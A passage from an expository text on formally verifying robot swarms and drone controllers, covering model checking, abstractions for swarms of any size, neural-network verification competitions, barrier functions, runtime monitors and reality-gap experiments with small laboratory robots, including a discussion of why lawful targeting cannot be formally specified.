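If each robot has 200 states, two robots have 40,000 joint states, three have 8 million, and four have 1.6 billion. This growth is called state explosion. Three robots that take turns in a varying order on an 8 × 8 grid have 2.8 billion joint states, and some of the three-robot checks took several hours. A faster computer helps little, because each additional robot multiplies the number of joint states by 200 or more.

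Engineers can reduce the number of states to check by treating equivalent arrangements of robots as one. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) does this by describing the robots' positions relative to one another instead of on a fixed grid. For three robots on an 8 × 8 grid, this model of the alpha algorithm had fewer reachable states than the fixed-grid model and gave the same results. Its counterexample was also shorter, with the endless loop beginning at the fifth state instead of after 15.

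Counting goes much further. Twenty robots with five states each have 5^20, or about 9.5 × 10^13, joint states. If the robots are identical and only the number in each state matters, the total is the number of ways to distribute 20 robots among five states:

(20 + 4)! / (20! × 4!) = 10,626

This simplification, called a counting abstraction, discards the identity of each robot. It also discards position if the five states are activities such as searching and resting. An engineer who uses such a model cannot express the requirement that no two drones come within a metre of each other, or that none leaves a given area. Adding position to the state brings back the state explosion. With the alpha model's 200 states per robot, and ignoring collisions, 20 robots have about 10^46 joint states and about 10^28 possible counts.

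In 2012, Konur, Dixon and Fisher used counting to check a swarm that forages for food, a different task from the alpha algorithm's. They used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely a property is to hold. Dixon and colleagues explain that this work ignored the robots' locations and checked properties such as the swarm's energy. Li, Miyazawa and colleagues (2017) report in *From Formalised State Machines to Implementations of Robotic Controllers* that the results agreed well with those of earlier simulations.

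A probability calculated in this way is only as accurate as the probabilities in the model, and checking the model exhaustively cannot correct any that are wrong for the real robots. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) lists a probabilistic model of the alpha algorithm whose creators estimated how often robots change state and then validated these estimates by simulation.

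### Proofs for a swarm of any size

A military swarm may lose drones during a mission, so a proof for exactly 20 drones may no longer apply after the first loss. Checking every swarm size separately is impossible if the size has no upper limit, and impractical even for modest sizes.

In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) model a swarm by following one robot in full and replacing all the others with a single abstract robot. The abstract robot records which states the others occupy, but not how many robots are in each. If a property holds in this model, it holds for a swarm of any size. If it fails, the result is inconclusive, because the abstract robot may do things that no actual group could.

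In that case their program looks for a cutoff, a number of robots beyond which adding more never changes the result. It compares the abstract model with actual groups of increasing size until one group can reproduce all the relevant behaviour of the model. Checking the sizes up to the cutoff then answers the question for all larger sizes.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this method to the alpha algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid. They thought that robots in larger swarms might keep in contact even though a group of three could fail to. The program found a cutoff of three, so the failure at three robots extends to every larger swarm. Every swarm of three or more robots therefore has at least one possible run in which a robot is lost for good, but the result doesn't show how often that happens. The model leaves out collision avoidance and lets robots share a square.

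Finding the cutoff took about nine minutes, and checking the group of three robots took 15 seconds. A group of five had 2.76 × 10^34 states, but the program checked them in about three minutes because it stores large sets of states as compact formulas. With seven robots, the program ran out of time.

The method can also prove that a swarm meets its requirement. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), the same two researchers checked a simpler group of robots. Their program checked two robots in less than a tenth of a second, and a theorem extended that result to groups of every size. An ordinary model checker had not finished building the model for 90 robots after an hour.

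No method always works, because the general problem of checking systems of unlimited size is undecidable. Some swarms have no cutoff, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio's program may run forever on them. They write that their conditions cover only a small fraction of possible swarms.

This limit applies even to very simple robots. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) studied robots that remember nothing from one step to the next and move around a ring of unknown size. An algorithm can decide every question about safety if the robots all act together, but not if they act at independent times. As with the alpha algorithm, the robots' timing matters more here than the length of their program. Sangnier and colleagues add that handwritten proofs for such robots have often contained errors, which is a reason to use automatic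 checking where possible.

### Smooth motion and exact starting points

Real robots move smoothly rather than from square to square, and proofs about smooth motion can be hard to find even for a tiny controller. Gauci and colleagues designed a controller that gathers small wheeled robots into a cluster. Each robot has a sensor that detects only whether another robot is straight ahead. The robot spins on the spot if there is one and otherwise drives backwards in a circle with a radius of about 14 centimetres. The controller has no memory and consists of four wheel speeds, which the designers found by searching a grid of possible values.

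In all ten of Li and colleagues' simulations of this controller, 20 robots gathered into a single cluster. However, the theorem quoted in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* (2021) shows only that one moving robot always reaches a stationary robot or a stationary circular cluster, and in a swarm the other robots are moving too. The paper also examines deadlocks, in which robots that follow the rule fail to gather.

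In *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems*, Schupp, Leofante and colleagues (2022) argue that most earlier proofs left out the physical motion that a swarm's behaviour may depend on. They use hybrid automata, which are finite-state machines with added quantities that change continuously, such as position or time. These quantities can take infinitely many values, so instead of listing the states one by one, a program calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach. If this region includes no unsafe state, the system is safe. The region usually also includes states the system cannot reach, so a safe system may fail the check.

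Their example is a swarm that comes to flash in unison, as some fireflies do. Each robot has a clock that runs from 0 to 1. When it reaches 1, the robot flashes and resets the clock to 0. Each robot that detects the flash multiplies its clock by a fixed number, or resets it to 0 if the result would be 1 or more. Suppose two robots start at 0 and 0.5, and the number is 1.3. When the second robot flashes, the first robot's clock jumps from 0.5 to 0.65. At the ninth flash, the first robot's clock has reached about 0.97, so multiplying it by 1.3 would take it past 1. It resets to 0 instead, and the two clocks agree from then on.

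Schupp and colleagues used a program to prove, in under four minutes of computing, that up to 280 robots synchronise if every clock starts at an exactly known value. A proof for one exact starting point covers little more than a careful simulation would. When each clock could start anywhere in an interval spanning 1% to 3% of the cycle, the program could verify two robots but not three within a one-minute limit. Uncertain clocks make the order in which the robots flash uncertain, so the program has to follow each possible order separately. By the time limit, it had often produced more than 10,000 branches.

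### Checking a model against real robots

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, combined a formal model with two simulators and a test on real hardware. They used a swarm of five robots in a cloakroom, where the robots look for three platforms and carry them to a delivery area. The arena measures 3.7 metres on each side. The robots must never enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one may be in the amber zone around it. Fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still outside the delivery area for more than ten seconds, which means none may in a swarm of five.

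The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and ten in a detailed one that included friction, collisions and sensor noise. They used the data to build counting models with six states, three for the robots' tasks and three for avoiding obstacles during them. They then checked about 55 properties in PRISM. The model based on the simple simulator violated both the rule about standing still and the fire-exit rule, the latter at its eleventh time step. The model based on the detailed simulator also violated the fire-exit rule, as did the real robots in five trials. Each trial lasted 200 seconds.

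| Average time per trial | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The swarm was unsafe in both simulators and with the real robots, but the detailed simulator underestimated how unsafe it was. More than one robot was in the amber zone for four times as long in the real trials as in simulation. Five trials are too few for precise figures when robots wander at random, and the tracking cameras recorded only between 79% and 90% of the robots' positions.

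The agreement is limited evidence for the method, because the robots searched at random and their controller contained no instruction to avoid the fire exit, so a violation was likely at every level. A harder test would be whether a swarm that passes the formal check also passes with physical robots. The formal models were also built from averages of the simulation data, so they could not reveal a danger that the simulators had missed. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest marking the exit with a radio beacon, redesigning the robots to avoid it, and repeating the whole process.

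### Proofs about the code

A model checker usually examines a design, and the program on the robot may differ from it. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this mismatch with RoboChart, a notation in which an engineer draws a controller as a state machine with an exact mathematical meaning. A tool then generates the robot's C++ code from the drawing. They used RoboChart for the clustering controller and for a swarm that moves towards a light. They did not define how the light-seeking robot checks whether it is in the light, because that depends on its sensors. Their tools could not yet describe the environment, and they left verifying emergent behaviour to future work.

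Engineers can also prove properties of the finished code, though until recently this was too expensive for most software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude worked on the compiled code, the instructions that the processor executes, and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

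The proofs cover 239 test programs that feed data into the libraries, for inputs of less than 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that each program finishes normally, without a crash or a memory error, on a model of a particular type of processor and operating system, but not that the libraries calculate the right answers.

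A week later the security company Zellic announced another such result, a proof that covers the execution of a complete Linux program on the x86 processors common in ordinary computers (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Zellic combined AI models with expert guidance. The proof is about the compiled program, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

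People can rely on these proofs without trusting the AI that wrote them. As Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, a small, separately verified program checks every step and rejects invalid proofs, so the AI has to try again. However, the checker cannot determine whether the proof establishes the right property. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the properties, the model and the assumptions. These choices can easily go wrong, as with the alpha algorithm, where the formula that worked for three robots would accept a swarm of four that had split in half.

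For hand-written swarm controllers, making proofs easier to produce should help most with verifying individual drones. A controller with a few states is far smaller than a typical software library, so engineers could plausibly prove that its compiled code follows the intended state machine, never crashes and never commands a speed above a set limit. AI may also help find proofs about whole groups, as it has for variants of the averaging rule, though it cannot make an undecidable problem decidable.

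Easier proofs also weaken one argument for insect-inspired control. Claude could prove useful facts about those 123 libraries, although nobody designed them to be as small as an insect's nervous system. If long conventional programs also become verifiable, engineers will have less reason to keep a controller tiny just to check it. Short rules would still help the people who decide which properties to prove and whether the model is realistic.

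### What a model of a weapon has to include

A proof covers only the events that its model allows. In the alpha model, a robot always detects a neighbour within range. Suppose that two robots, A and B, are side by side and heading north, and that jamming prevents A from detecting B for a single step:

| Step | Robot A | Robot B | Distance north to south |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | heading north, falsely registers no neighbour | heading north | 0 squares |
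| 1 | has turned and moved one square south | has moved one square north | 2 squares |
| 2 | continues south | has turned and moved one square south | 2 squares |
| 3 onwards | continues south | continues south | 2 squares |

At step 1 the robots really are out of range, so B turns round too. Both then head south at the same speed, each searching for the other, and they never meet. Dixon and colleagues' proof for two robots is correct, but a single lost message can make its conclusion false.

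Engineers can model jamming by allowing messages to disappear. If any message may disappear at any time, no controller can guarantee radio contact. To prove that the drones will stay in contact, engineers must then assume how much jamming there will be, and whether that assumption holds depends on the enemy.

Wind makes the search larger. Suppose a gust at each step may leave a drone on course or push it one square in any of four directions. A swarm of 20 drones has 5^20 possible outcomes at each step, the same number as before (about 9.5 × 10^13). Engineers can calculate with regions of positions instead of individual ones. Schupp and colleagues did this with clock values, but could not verify three robots when the starting values were slightly uncertain.

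A drone's sensors do not directly measure whether an object is civilian, so engineers can prove only that no drone attacks an object that its recognition software has labelled civilian. The proof does not establish that the label is correct.

The model can also include an opponent. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) uses the example of a swarm of unknown size attacking a position defended by a robot cannon. The defender can direct an electromagnetic pulse at a location, which prevents robots from moving there. The method checks whether any number of attackers could reach a forbidden state. It can consider every sequence of the moves that engineers have listed, but a real enemy may use an unlisted move, such as a decoy.

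During a mission, a small program called a runtime monitor can check some assumptions by comparing what is happening with what the model allows. Luckcuck and colleagues list a tool that generates monitors for an autonomous rover from formal descriptions. A similar monitor on an armed drone could measure the wind and count lost messages, and designers could make the drone hold its fire when either exceeded the limits in the proof. The monitor would not help against a decoy that looks like a real target to every sensor on board.

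## Proving properties of learned controllers

A neural network turns continuously varying sensor readings into an action through thousands or millions of multiplications and additions, so it has no short list of states for a model checker to search. Once training ends, however, the network is a fixed mathematical function, and engineers can prove facts about its output for every input in a given range.

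### Bounds on a network's output

A verification query consists of a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the output. A program searches for a proof that the condition holds for every input in the set, or for a counterexample, and may run out of time before finding either.

Most of the networks that researchers verify contain ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. Suppose that a drone has drifted *x* metres from its lane, where *x* lies between −1 (left) and 1 (right). A network of two neurons sets the speed at which it returns:

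- neuron 1 = max(0, 2*x*)
- neuron 2 = max(0, −*x*)
- speed = neuron 1 + neuron 2

The engineer wants a proof that the speed never exceeds 2.5 metres per second. One method is bound propagation, which calculates a lower and an upper limit for each neuron and carries them forward layer by layer, as *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) describes. Neuron 1 stays between 0 and 2 and neuron 2 between 0 and 1, so the speed is at most 3. This limit is correct but too high to prove the property. It adds the two neurons' maximum values, although no single drift can produce both. Splitting the inputs at zero gives tighter limits:

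| Drift *x* | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0 to 2 |

The two halves cover every possible drift, so the speed never exceeds 2 and the property holds. If the engineer had asked for a limit of 1.5, the program could have returned the counterexample *x* = 1, which gives a speed of 2.

Constraint solving looks for a counterexample with algebra instead. Each neuron is either on and outputs its sum, or off and outputs zero. Once the program has set every neuron to on or off, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which computers solve quickly. With neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, a speed above 2.5 would need 2*x* > 2.5 and *x* ≤ 1, which is impossible. The other three combinations can't produce a speed above 2.5 either, so there is no counterexample.

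Each neuron has two cases, so two neurons have four combinations and 300 have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that these either-or choices make the search grow so fast. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program of the same name that reduced the problem by postponing these choices. The program solves the linear part first and considers a neuron's two cases separately only when it has to. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used Reluplex to look for inputs that fool a network, reports that the program can often ignore many of the choices.

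### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

Reluplex became known for checking a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The prototype had 45 networks. Each took five numbers describing the encounter, and the lowest of its five outputs determined the advice. Each network had 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, which made it about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could analyse. Some of the original checks took days, and others never finished.

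Researchers now use the same networks as a standard test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The property held in 139 cases and failed in 47. Faster verification revealed these failures quickly but did not make the networks safer.

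The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 sets of queries, compared with eight teams and 25 sets in the previous year's event, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with repeated splitting, as in the drone example. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track. Its results varied greatly between tasks:

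| Task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simplified quadrotor | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising objects as a camera moves | 0.5–7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
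| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

How hard a network is to verify depends at least as much on the set of inputs as on the network's size. Each query about the large image classifier covers small changes to a single picture. In the moving-camera task, the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers in a millionth of a second. The ACAS Xu queries cover much wider ranges, but for only five input numbers.

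Some networks are also hard to verify because they encode logic puzzles. One set of queries translates puzzles called 3-SAT problems into networks, so that finding a counterexample solves the puzzle. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, no method can verify every network in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size) unless P equals NP, which is an open question. Four tools still settled all 100 puzzles, which had up to 100 variables.

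Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One image classifier, trained to withstand small changes to its input, labelled 84% of test images correctly. For 66% of all test images, a program could also prove that no such change would alter the label. Training the same type of network to withstand changes four times as large reduced these figures to 57% and 35%.

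The verification tools also make mistakes. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. ACT, another tool, reported that all 200 vision transformer properties held, but the organisers of that task had removed most of the cases that could expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other tasks. Rounding causes further problems because many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although the network uses rounded numbers. The competition does not yet require proofs that a separate program can check, as is possible with Claude's proofs about compiled code. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

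AI is making such tools easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, and it came second in the main track with no wrong answers.

All these proofs concern what a network outputs for a given input. In flight, a network's output moves its drone, which changes the network's next input and, in a swarm, the inputs of neighbouring drones. To prove that drones in a swarm never collide, engineers need a property that remains true under this feedback.

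### Learning a safety certificate with the controller

A barrier function assigns a number to each state of the drones. The number is zero or more only if the drones can still avoid a collision. The controller may let the number fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all once it reaches zero. Drones that start with a number of zero or more therefore never collide.

Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, use a barrier function that engineers can write by hand. Take two drones that must stay 2 metres apart and can each brake at 5 metres per second squared. If they approach each other at a relative speed of *v*, they need *v*²/20 metres to stop. With *d* as the distance between them, the barrier function is

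*h* = √(20(*d* − 2)) − *v*

When the drones are 3 metres apart and closing at 4 metres per second, *h* is about 0.47, so they can still brake in time. At 2.5 metres and the same speed, *h* is about −0.84, and the drones would come closer than 2 metres even with full braking.

Formulas for barrier functions are difficult to find for machines with complicated flight dynamics and limited motor power. *GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) trains one neural network to act as the barrier function and another to control the drones. Both are graph neural networks, which accept any number of neighbours. Each drone is a node linked to the drones and obstacles within its sensing radius. A neighbour's influence fades to zero at the edge of that radius, so the barrier value does not jump when a drone enters or leaves.

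Training with eight simulated drones takes about three hours on one graphics processor. The program runs the current controller and labels a state safe if no collision follows within a set number of steps, usually 32, and unsafe if there is already a collision. It then adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the barrier condition in the sampled states.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a single barrier function of this kind protects a swarm of any size, provided the condition holds in every possible state. Training checks the condition only in sampled states, so they call the trained network a "candidate". Its simulation results are test evidence but do not complete the proof.

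That record is good for simple flight models. With 1,024 drones and 128 obstacles, more than 98% of the drones reached their goals without a collision, so up to 20 did not. In complex simulations with nonlinear flight dynamics, the success rate was over 55%, which is low for a safety system but far better than the less than 10% an earlier version achieved. The certificate covers only collisions, so a drone can still fail by getting stuck, and drones blocked one another more often as the space became crowded. Zhang and colleagues also tested the method on small Crazyflie drones, eight of which exchanged places in flight.

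Hand-written barrier functions were easier to read than the learned version but did not do better in these simulations. With a cautious setting, they were about as safe, but fewer drones reached their goals. With a looser setting, the motors reached their limits and the drones collided more often. A version that calculated all the drones' actions centrally became too slow beyond 32 drones.

The theorem also assumes that the drones start in a safe state, sense their surroundings correctly and all use the same controller. An enemy drone, or a friendly one with a damaged motor, violates the last assumption. *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions* (2025) explicitly states another assumption, that only machines within a set radius affect a drone's safety. This assumption can fail. By the braking formula, two drones that approach each other at 50 metres per second need 125 metres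 to stop, so a sensing radius of 100 metres would be too short.

Verification tools could in principle prove that a candidate certificate is valid. But the certificates in the 2026 competition cover systems with only two to six state variables, and each proof has to cover the whole range of states, not just a small region around one example. For a drone with three neighbours on a flat surface, the relative positions and velocities alone add up to 12 state variables.

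### A monitor that overrides the controller

Engineers can verify a small backup program instead of the learned controller and have it take control when the learned controller is about to cause an accident. This design, the Simplex architecture, has three parts: a capable but unverified controller, a simple, verified backup controller, and a decision module that switches between them.

In Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues' version, every drone carries all three parts. Ten times a second, the decision module checks whether the worst possible actions by the drone and its neighbours could make an accident unavoidable before the next check. Suppose again that two drones are 3 metres apart and closing at 4 metres per second. They can still brake in time, but if both accelerate towards each other for a tenth of a second, they will be 2.55 metres apart and closing at 5 metres per second. They would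 then need to be 3.25 metres apart to brake in time, so the backup has to take over now. At the current closing speed of 4 metres per second, the decision module can leave the main controller in charge only if the drones are at least 3.7 metres apart. Mehmood and colleagues use a slightly simpler formula, based on how fast the barrier function can fall.

They proved that drones with this monitor never come too close to each other, whatever the main controller does. The main controller could be a neural network, but in their flocking test it was the Reynolds model, a classic set of three rules by which each drone avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their velocity and moves towards their centre. In a 50-second simulation, 15 drones following these rules alone broke the distance limit several times before the flock settled after about 40 seconds. With the monitor, there were no violations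 and the flock settled after about 18 seconds. The backup was in control only 2.47% of the time.

So a short, readable rule needed the same protection as a learned controller would. In this design, only the monitor and backup have to be simple.

The proof assumes that every drone runs the monitor, starts in a safe state, knows its neighbours' positions and velocities accurately, and moves as the model predicts. Each drone in a pair is responsible for half of the braking, so the two don't have to agree on a manoeuvre by radio. The guarantee no longer holds if a neighbour fails to do its half or if a sensor is jammed or deceived. Mehmood and colleagues tested the design only in simulation.

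Even the backup controller need not be verified in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) let unverified software propose a sequence of commands that starts with the main controller's next command and ends in a state that is safe indefinitely. For example, a small drone might end by landing, and a group of fast aircraft might end by flying in separate circles, giving people time to intervene. The decision module simulates the sequence and accepts it only if it is safe throughout. If the sequence fails or the check takes too long, the aircraft continue with the last sequence that passed.

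In their main example, 15 simulated F-16s start around a circle and have to cross it. With only the neural networks in control, two aircraft collide. With the decision module, all 15 cross while staying at least 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) apart. They form something like a roundabout, which none of the software describes, so the guarantee made the separation predictable but not the group's path. The guarantee depends on an accurate model of the aircraft and on having a safe sequence ready at the start. The formal version treats the group as one system with one decision module, so a real swarm would need reliable links to share its state.

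A monitor can enforce any limit that it can measure and act on in time. For example, it could keep an armed drone inside an area or make the drone land after 20 minutes, as long as its estimates of position and time are accurate.

### Extracting a readable model

Engineers can also use learning to find a controller that people can read. Coppola, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *A model-based framework for learning transparent swarm behaviors*, divide what a robot can sense into a short list of local states. In their simplest task, robots must gather, and each robot senses only how many neighbours it has, from zero to seven. Its whole controller is eight probabilities, which give its chance of moving instead of staying still for each number of neighbours.

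The method learns from 500 simulations in which the robots follow random rules. A neural network learns to estimate how well the whole swarm is doing from the proportion of robots in each local state. A program uses this network to identify the local states associated with good results. In the gathering tasks, these are the states in which a robot has at least one neighbour. Separately, the program counts how often a robot passes from one local state to another after each action. It turns these counts into a table of probabilities and uses the table to choose the rule most likely to bring a robot into a desired state.

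Here the neural network helps design a minimal-cognition controller that no one wrote by hand, but the network does not control the robots. In three of the four tasks, the controller performed as well as rules from a standard evolutionary method. The evolutionary method used hundreds of times as many simulations in the gathering tasks.

The table also lets engineers look for two kinds of failure. In a deadlock the swarm stops changing before it reaches its goal, and in a livelock it keeps changing but never gets there. Checks on two tasks found problems that most readers would not guess from the list of probabilities. In the gathering task, a robot with no neighbours could not get three or more through its own movements. If reaching the goal ever required this, the swarm might cycle through worse arrangements forever. In the foraging task, robots at a nest decide whether to go out for food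 according to how the food supply has changed. If all of them sensed the steepest fall, none would go out and the swarm would not recover.

These checks examine one robot's transitions, so most of the work does not grow with the swarm, whereas the number of joint states in model checking does. However, they give a weaker guarantee. A pass means that, according to the model, each robot has some chance of reaching a desired state, but not that it will do so within any particular time. Coppola and colleagues warn that the general checks may miss some deadlocks and livelocks. The table is also valid only if the other robots behave as they did in the random runs, which stops being true once they all adopt the improved rule.

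In another gathering task, the robots always had to drive forward, which should have made it hard to stay together. The optimised rule used their collision avoidance as a brake, so robots pushing against each other came to rest. Although the rule is readable, someone who read only the rule would miss this, because collision avoidance is handled by a different part of the software. All the tests were simulations, with training on groups of one to 30 robots, or up to 20 for foraging.

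### Motion and recognition

Barrier functions and monitors work because engineers can state the required conditions mathematically. "Never closer than 2 metres" and "never outside this area" are inequalities about positions. A sensor may measure a position wrongly, but nobody disputes what the conditions mean. "Attack only lawful targets", however, has no agreed formal specification, so a verification program cannot prove that a controller, whether learned or simple, satisfies it.

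Part of the difficulty is defining what a target looks like. To specify that a drone recognises tanks, an engineer would have to define, in terms of pixel values, every image that shows a tank. Engineers train networks on examples because they cannot write this definition. Even a perfect definition of a tank's appearance would not settle whether an attack is lawful. A truck carrying ammunition can look the same from above as one carrying wounded people, and a fighter who has surrendered may still be wearing the same uniform. Lawfulness also depends on the expected harm to nearby civilians, which an image of the target does not show.

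Verification researchers usually avoid the problem by starting from an image that a person has already labelled and proving that the network gives the same answer for every slightly altered version. In the competition's object-detection task, for example, at least one of the network's boxes must still identify the same object after any small change to the image. This is useful against some kinds of interference. But if a network mistakes an ambulance for an army truck, a proof of stability shows only that it will make the same mistake for all similar images.

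A more ambitious approach uses a second network to generate the images. In one competition task, a generator turns a distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings into a picture of a vehicle ahead. The tools then check whether another network estimates the distance correctly for every picture generated from a range of these inputs. The specification therefore concerns the distance to a vehicle instead of individual pixels. The two best tools proved the property in eight cases, found counterexamples in 12 and left one unsettled. However, such a proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to a vehicle under a camouflage net if the generator never learned to draw one.

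Testing is therefore still the main evidence about recognition, and its results depend on where the test images come from. One of the traffic-sign networks in the competition correctly identified 96% of German signs, 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese signs, although its developers had kept only the sign types that the countries share. An enemy trying to be misidentified could presumably cause a larger drop in accuracy.

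A minimal controller can make a proof easy without resolving this difficulty. Suppose its rule is to attack any object that is more than 5 metres long and has a patch hotter than 60 °C. An engineer could prove in minutes that the drone never attacks when either reading is below its limit. The proof is easy because the rule replaces "lawful target" with a target signature, a few measurable features that military vehicles often have. A bus with a warm engine has them too, and so may a burning car or a decoy with a heater, so the drone could attack any of these without violating the proven property.

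Some weapons already in use rely on signatures of this sort. Relying on them can be reasonable where few other objects match, such as on the open sea, but this depends on the location rather than the controller. Adding conditions to exclude buses would make the rule longer, and each condition would need features that reliably separate buses from military vehicles, which is the same recognition problem. A learned recogniser may well distinguish a bus from a tank more often than two thresholds can, but its designers can support that claim only with tests.

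## Experiments with real robots

Proofs and simulations describe models of robots, so engineers still have to test whether real robots behave the same way. For swarms, most of the evidence comes from laboratory robots small enough to hold in one hand. Researchers usually design a controller in simulation, load it onto the robots unchanged and compare the results with the simulation. The difference is called the reality gap. If simple controllers make swarms easier to predict, they should have a smaller reality gap than neural networks.

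### Neural networks, a state machine and a random walk

Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, tested this with 20 e-pucks, two-wheeled robots 7 centimetres wide, in a walled arena of 4.91 square metres. Each robot could sense obstacles, light, the shade of the floor, and the number and rough direction of its neighbours. The swarm had five missions, each lasting two or three minutes:

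| Mission | What the robots had to do |
|---|---|
| Aggregation | Gather on one of two black areas |
| Homing | Gather on a single black area |
| Foraging | Travel back and forth between black "food" areas and a white "nest" |
| Shelter | Gather in a white area with walls on three sides |
| Directional gate | Pass through a gate from north to south, with a penalty for the wrong direction |

The researchers compared nine versions of neuro-evolution, the artificial evolution of neural networks. The simplest version, EvoStick, adjusts the 50 weights of a network that connects 25 inputs directly to the two wheels. The others use more advanced search algorithms, an extra layer of neurons, or networks whose wiring can change during evolution.

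Their main comparison was with Chocolate, a program that builds a finite-state machine with at most four states from 12 ready-made modules. Six are behaviours: explore, stop, approach or avoid light, and approach or avoid neighbours. The other six are conditions for switching between behaviours, such as a black floor or a certain number of neighbours. The researchers also included a random walk, in which a robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and drives on.

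Each design method ran ten times per mission and produced a new controller each time, so the study covered 450 evolved networks. Each run could use up to 200,000 simulations. The simulator added noise and varied the starting positions, which are standard precautions against the reality gap. The researchers tested the controllers on the robots without adjusting them and kept every result.

In simulation, the networks did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better, and all of them clearly beat the random walk. On the real robots, the networks scored only slightly higher than the random walk. Chocolate's scores also fell, but by less, and it did significantly better than every version of neuro-evolution. The differences between the networks disappeared, so the advanced algorithms had no practical advantage over EvoStick.

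The robots' movements are more informative about predictability than the scores. In simulation, the networks steered the robots in orderly circles. In the real arena, some robots' paths were squashed and irregular, and the robots tended to cluster, mostly against the walls. The Chocolate swarms moved similarly in both settings. An engineer who had watched only the simulations could have roughly predicted what a Chocolate swarm would do, but would have been wrong about the networks.

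### Overfitting to the simulator

Hasselmann and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, which means fitting accidental features of the training data. Their simulated robots slipped past one another and along walls, whereas friction made real robots stick. Real robots also differ slightly in their sensors and motors. A program that runs 200,000 simulations keeps whatever raises the score, including tricks that work only with simulated friction. Chocolate has fewer ways to overfit because such tricks are harder to produce with its 12 fixed modules than with 50 freely adjustable weights.

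The random walk provides some support for this explanation, because no program had optimised it and it scored about the same in simulation and reality. Hasselmann and colleagues conclude that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that optimisation had exploited its remaining errors. However, the random walk ignores light, floor colour and neighbours, so it could not have revealed errors in how the simulator modelled the sensors that detect them.

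A later experiment gives a clearer example of overfitting. Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024), in *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, gave eight e-pucks an artificial version of ants' chemical trails. Each robot could shine ultraviolet light on a coated floor, which turned the floor magenta, and the colour faded within about 50 seconds. In one mission, the robots had to find a narrow gate and gather in an area beyond it. The evolved network made them follow the walls until they reached the gate. This worked in simulation, but the real robots got stuck along the walls and did worse than a random walk.

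In another mission, the robots had to keep moving until a blue light came on and then stop. The evolved robots moved gradually towards the walls and stopped there at about the time the light usually appeared, so they sometimes scored well without reacting to it. The same problem occurred in simulation, so a perfect simulator would not have prevented it. Anyone who judged the controller by its score could have wrongly believed that the robots would stop when signalled.

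### Restricted choices or hand-written rules

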